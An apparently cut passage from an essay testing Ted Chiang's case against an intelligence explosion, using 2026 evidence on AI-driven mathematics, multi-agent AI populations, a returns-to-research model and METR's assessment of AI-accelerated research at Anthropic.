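Few people took part in the work itself, which David Turturean and Jim Halverson led. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Halverson also checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the version written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. After the first success, PSI set the system on related problems, and it improved the result twice along the way. Blanc and colleagues, who had settled a special case that August, then worked through the proof and wrote an explanation for other experts, with help from Anthropic's public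 models.

A few people and an unknown number of AI instances did in three days what specialists had failed to do in 18 years. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The proof is good evidence that a hard problem may not need a large community working on it at the time, but this AI drew on centuries of mathematics.

Other cases involved equally small teams. Scientific American describes a researcher named Ragavan who gave an open problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that coordinates four agents by default. He let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. After several rounds it produced a proof he believed was sound. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who generated solutions to combinatorial conjectures with an AI setup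 on her laptop, but cautions that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. None of these AIs worked alone in Chiang's sense, but they had far fewer collaborators than his account of progress would lead us to expect.

### AI populations left to themselves

*TerraLingua* (2026) is the closest real test of Chiang's hothouse experiment. Researchers put twenty AI agents running on a language model into a simulated world and did not intervene. The agents had to find food on a grid. Each lived for at most 100 steps but could produce offspring and leave written notes that later agents could read and revise. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

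Many populations died out early. In the standard version, with scarce food and little guidance, they lasted 1,671 steps on average, or about 17 full lifespans. When the researchers urged the agents to be creative, the agents each wrote nearly twice as many notes but neglected food and offspring, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. Populations with abundant food and a longer memory lasted only 419 steps on average. The researchers suspect that the longer memory overburdened the agents, since populations with that change alone also died out sooner than the standard ones.

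Surviving populations sometimes built on what earlier agents had left. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, and later to a master plan and a formal protocol for sharing energy. These agents kept a culture going better than Chiang's digients did. But they had little to invent, because the simulation allowed only a fixed list of actions, so no population could have progressed toward technological sophistication. Another language model labeled which notes descended from which, and its labels may overstate the continuity between them.

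Language models can also pass on a language. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that only sufficiently strong models developed a new language together, but weaker models could then learn it from them. The paper concludes that today's models have the basic ingredients of cumulative culture.

A much larger population achieved less on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon had about 2.6 million members. Li, Li and Zhou found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that these agents interacted constantly but hardly influenced one another. They ignored feedback, no lasting leaders emerged, and the community had no shared memory.

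*Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes livelier activity among 27,269 Moltbook agents, who were discussing government and economics within days. The researchers leave open whether the agents were coordinating or only repeating patterns from their training data. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that people could control accounts and pose as AIs, so some of the apparent agents may have been people.

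Moltbook had far more agents than TerraLingua, but TerraLingua's agents had a reason to cooperate and a written record that other agents used. That fits the collective-brain account, in which a larger population helps only if people learn from one another. But more contact isn't always better. *TerraLingua* cites research in which groups of language models innovated most when each model was connected to only some of the others.

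### Would a million copies prove Chiang wrong?

Evans and his co-authors accept much of Chiang's picture of progress but still expect an intelligence explosion. They think it will resemble the growth of a city, with billions of people and even more AI agents working together, and they call the idea of a single giant mind almost certainly wrong. They note that language, writing and bureaucracy each let people achieve things together that no individual understood. But those people had brains of a fixed size and could share their thoughts only slowly, so machines might not need to progress in the same way.

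The distinction between one mind and many may also matter little in practice. Yudkowsky wrote that a hundred agents have the same consequences as one if they pursue goals coherently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, and a well-run population of AI copies could meet that description.

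A million cooperating copies of an AI would be a society, so they would fit Chiang's thesis that progress happens in societies. But they would also greatly weaken that thesis as an objection to Good, because it is reassuring only if the society has to be ours, with its billions of people and slow succession of generations. De Vries doubts that even eight billion AIs emulating human civilization would bring about a singularity. He may be right, but the reason can't be a shortage of minds, because a company with enough computers can start as many as it needs.

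## Can AI keep improving AI?

The third premise is that a system cannot keep improving its own design. If so, a company could run a million copies of an AI and find that together they can't design anything much better than themselves. Chiang gave several arguments for this premise in the New Yorker essay.

### The I.Q. ladder and the knobs

Chiang wrote that an intelligence explosion assumes a person with an I.Q. of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's I.Q. from 300 to 350. He saw no reason to think intelligence works that way. cowtrix replies that the 50-point step makes the idea sound harder than it is. A teacher with an I.Q. of 300 might well produce a student with 301, and fifty such steps add up to the same gain.

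Small steps are enough only if they don't become much harder along the way, and I.Q. scores don't measure how hard each step is. They rank people against one another, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to compare with. People have also never had a fair chance to improve themselves this way, because nobody knows how to redesign an adult brain, whereas engineers can change any part of an AI program.

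Chiang also doubted that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that we could turn without understanding how the mind works. cowtrix answers that AI has such a knob, computing power, and that developers already increase it without understanding the resulting networks. That is a good answer for the AI industry, but a lone AI can't increase its computing power unless somebody gives it more chips. Without them, it would have to improve its software.

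### The compiler that compiles itself

Even cowtrix thinks Chiang's comparison with compilers is quite a good one. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine instructions. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very fast programs, but has to translate it with an old compiler that produces slow ones. The new compiler then works correctly but runs slowly. The programmer next uses it to translate its own source code, which yields a version that does the same job much faster. Repeating this step gains nothing, because the fast version turns the same source code into the same instructions.

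The gains stop because the source code never changes. A compiler can't improve its own method of translation, so a programmer has to. AI research, however, consists largely of changing the design of AI systems.

*When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a small task of this kind that the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't mean that real training runs could become 52 times faster. But the newer models found improvements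 that the older ones had missed, something a compiler translating itself can never do.

### How general can a mind be?

Chiang asked how far anyone can tune a system for situations it has never encountered. Chollet had gone further and denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

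In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that the real world is far more orderly than a random selection of possible problems, and that some methods cope with more of its order than others. In his coin-toss illustration, a program that always gives heads a 73% chance is right only about coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so it can learn the bias of any coin from a few hundred tosses. But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a probability of one-third for heads, whereas a person would soon notice the pattern. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that would learn every sequence a short program can generate but is too demanding for any real computer.

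So generality comes in degrees, and humans don't have the highest degree possible. This supports cowtrix's suggestion that the limit may lie far above us, but it doesn't show how much work each further degree would take.

The work needed to keep improving AI could grow very quickly. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy noted that computers' chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially. The post argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

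That conclusion depends on the rating scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, and a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1. Each 100-point gain multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially.

### A model of returns to research

It is easier to measure how efficiently software uses computing power. Let A be the software efficiency of AI, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be the total research effort so far, and suppose that

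A = R^r.

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. If AIs do all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

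| Returns to research (r) | Length of successive doublings, in months | Efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 and so on | about 64 times the original |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 and so on | 8 times the original |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 and so on | 4 times the original |

When r is 2, the doubling times add up to no more than about 41 months, however many we count. Efficiency would be infinite by then, which is impossible, so r would have to fall sooner, though a great deal could happen before it did.

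When r is 0.5, AI never stops improving AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The third premise is false in this case, yet no explosion follows. Chiang's conclusion therefore holds whenever r is below 1, even if self-improvement never stops.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, were less sure. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large enough that the ranges also included values below 1.

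They also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing power grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85 and the efficiency of AI software at 1.1. They guessed that computing power contributes about two-thirds of research input and people the rest. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

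This estimate of r is so close to 1 that, given the data behind it, we can't tell whether the true value is above or below 1. Language-model researchers borrow ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that computer vision researchers made popular, and OpenAI borrows from universities. Neither measure of effort properly counts such borrowing, so Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher. They also had to assume that software progress had been steady, and they consider the evidence for that weak.

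### Waiting for experiments

A worse problem with the simple model is that it leaves out the chips AI researchers need to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

If computing power contributes two-thirds of research input and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce increases research output by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Doublings then speed up only if r is above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are lower. Even the case with r = 2 no longer explodes, because its doublings take 12, 13.5 and 15 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6.

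Chips could be an even tighter bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill cite earlier work in which extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments were enough. If experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, extra researchers couldn't make up for the shortage, and progress would depend on the supply of chips whatever the value of r. But more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

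Yudkowsky already allowed for some of this when he guessed that a thousandfold speedup in thinking might bring fifty times the progress. He also guessed that processors 1,000 times faster, with the same researchers, would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5, so he evidently thought ideas were scarcer than computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) has a similar implication. It takes software progress to be proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so 1,000 times as much labor gives about 45 times the progress. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the same labor gives only 10 times the progress, but even that would fit a decade of progress into a year without any runaway feedback.

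Data may be another bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill write that an intelligence explosion would be less likely if most software progress came from better training data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of this question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for. The study compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Patel argues that this is ordinary machine-learning work, which AIs could take over. They would still be filtering text that people wrote, so self-improvement would still depend on human culture for its raw material.

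Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that AIs can only improve a score after somebody has defined it, and that finding a score worth improving is most of the job. Patel suggested several measures that would be hard to game, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. These are plausible tests of a finished AI, but they are less useful for choosing among many half-tested ideas for the next one.

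### Anthropic's acceleration

The best evidence of a working self-improvement loop comes from inside Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

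Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

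Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high because it leaves out the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Once he includes it, AI's share falls below half. One could count the extra chips as an indirect effect of AI, since a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who work faster, but a lone AI on fixed hardware wouldn't get them.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions cover details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would most want to see.

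METR's estimate is strong evidence that AI can help to improve AI, but we can infer little about r from it. If AI takes over a larger share of the work, research speeds up even when r is well below 1, and each doubling can start to take longer again once there is no more work to take over. Anthropic's staff and chips also increased throughout the period, whereas in the model the chips are fixed and there is no staff.

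Still, the size of the effect surprised people who study the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that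 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds less to METR's measurements than it might seem to.

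### A slower forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI improving AI will lead to explosive progress soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he explained that an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. The feedback would also have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement, and Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence. He put the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

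Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of an explosion above 50%. He thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. The two agreed that their estimates were not hugely different and that either was high enough to require a plan. Erdil's reasons resemble Chiang's, since both expect something to hold back AI's self-improvement, but Erdil's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance within three years is very far from Chiang's view that the singularity will probably never come.

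### What people still do

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July analysis, METR (2026) calculated that if researchers had previously spent half their time on coding, eight times as much code of the same quality would make them about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive.

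AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain that large very unlikely, and estimated that even a real fourfold speedup of labor would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster.

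People still choose the problems and judge the results. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

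People also review the code, which has become another bottleneck at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if people keep 5% of the work and do it no faster than before, the whole process can run at most 20 times faster, however fast the AI becomes. A larger speedup requires AI to take over the judging as well.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude is getting better at such judgments. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, leaving room for improvement, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models'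 suggestions won only about 20% of the time.
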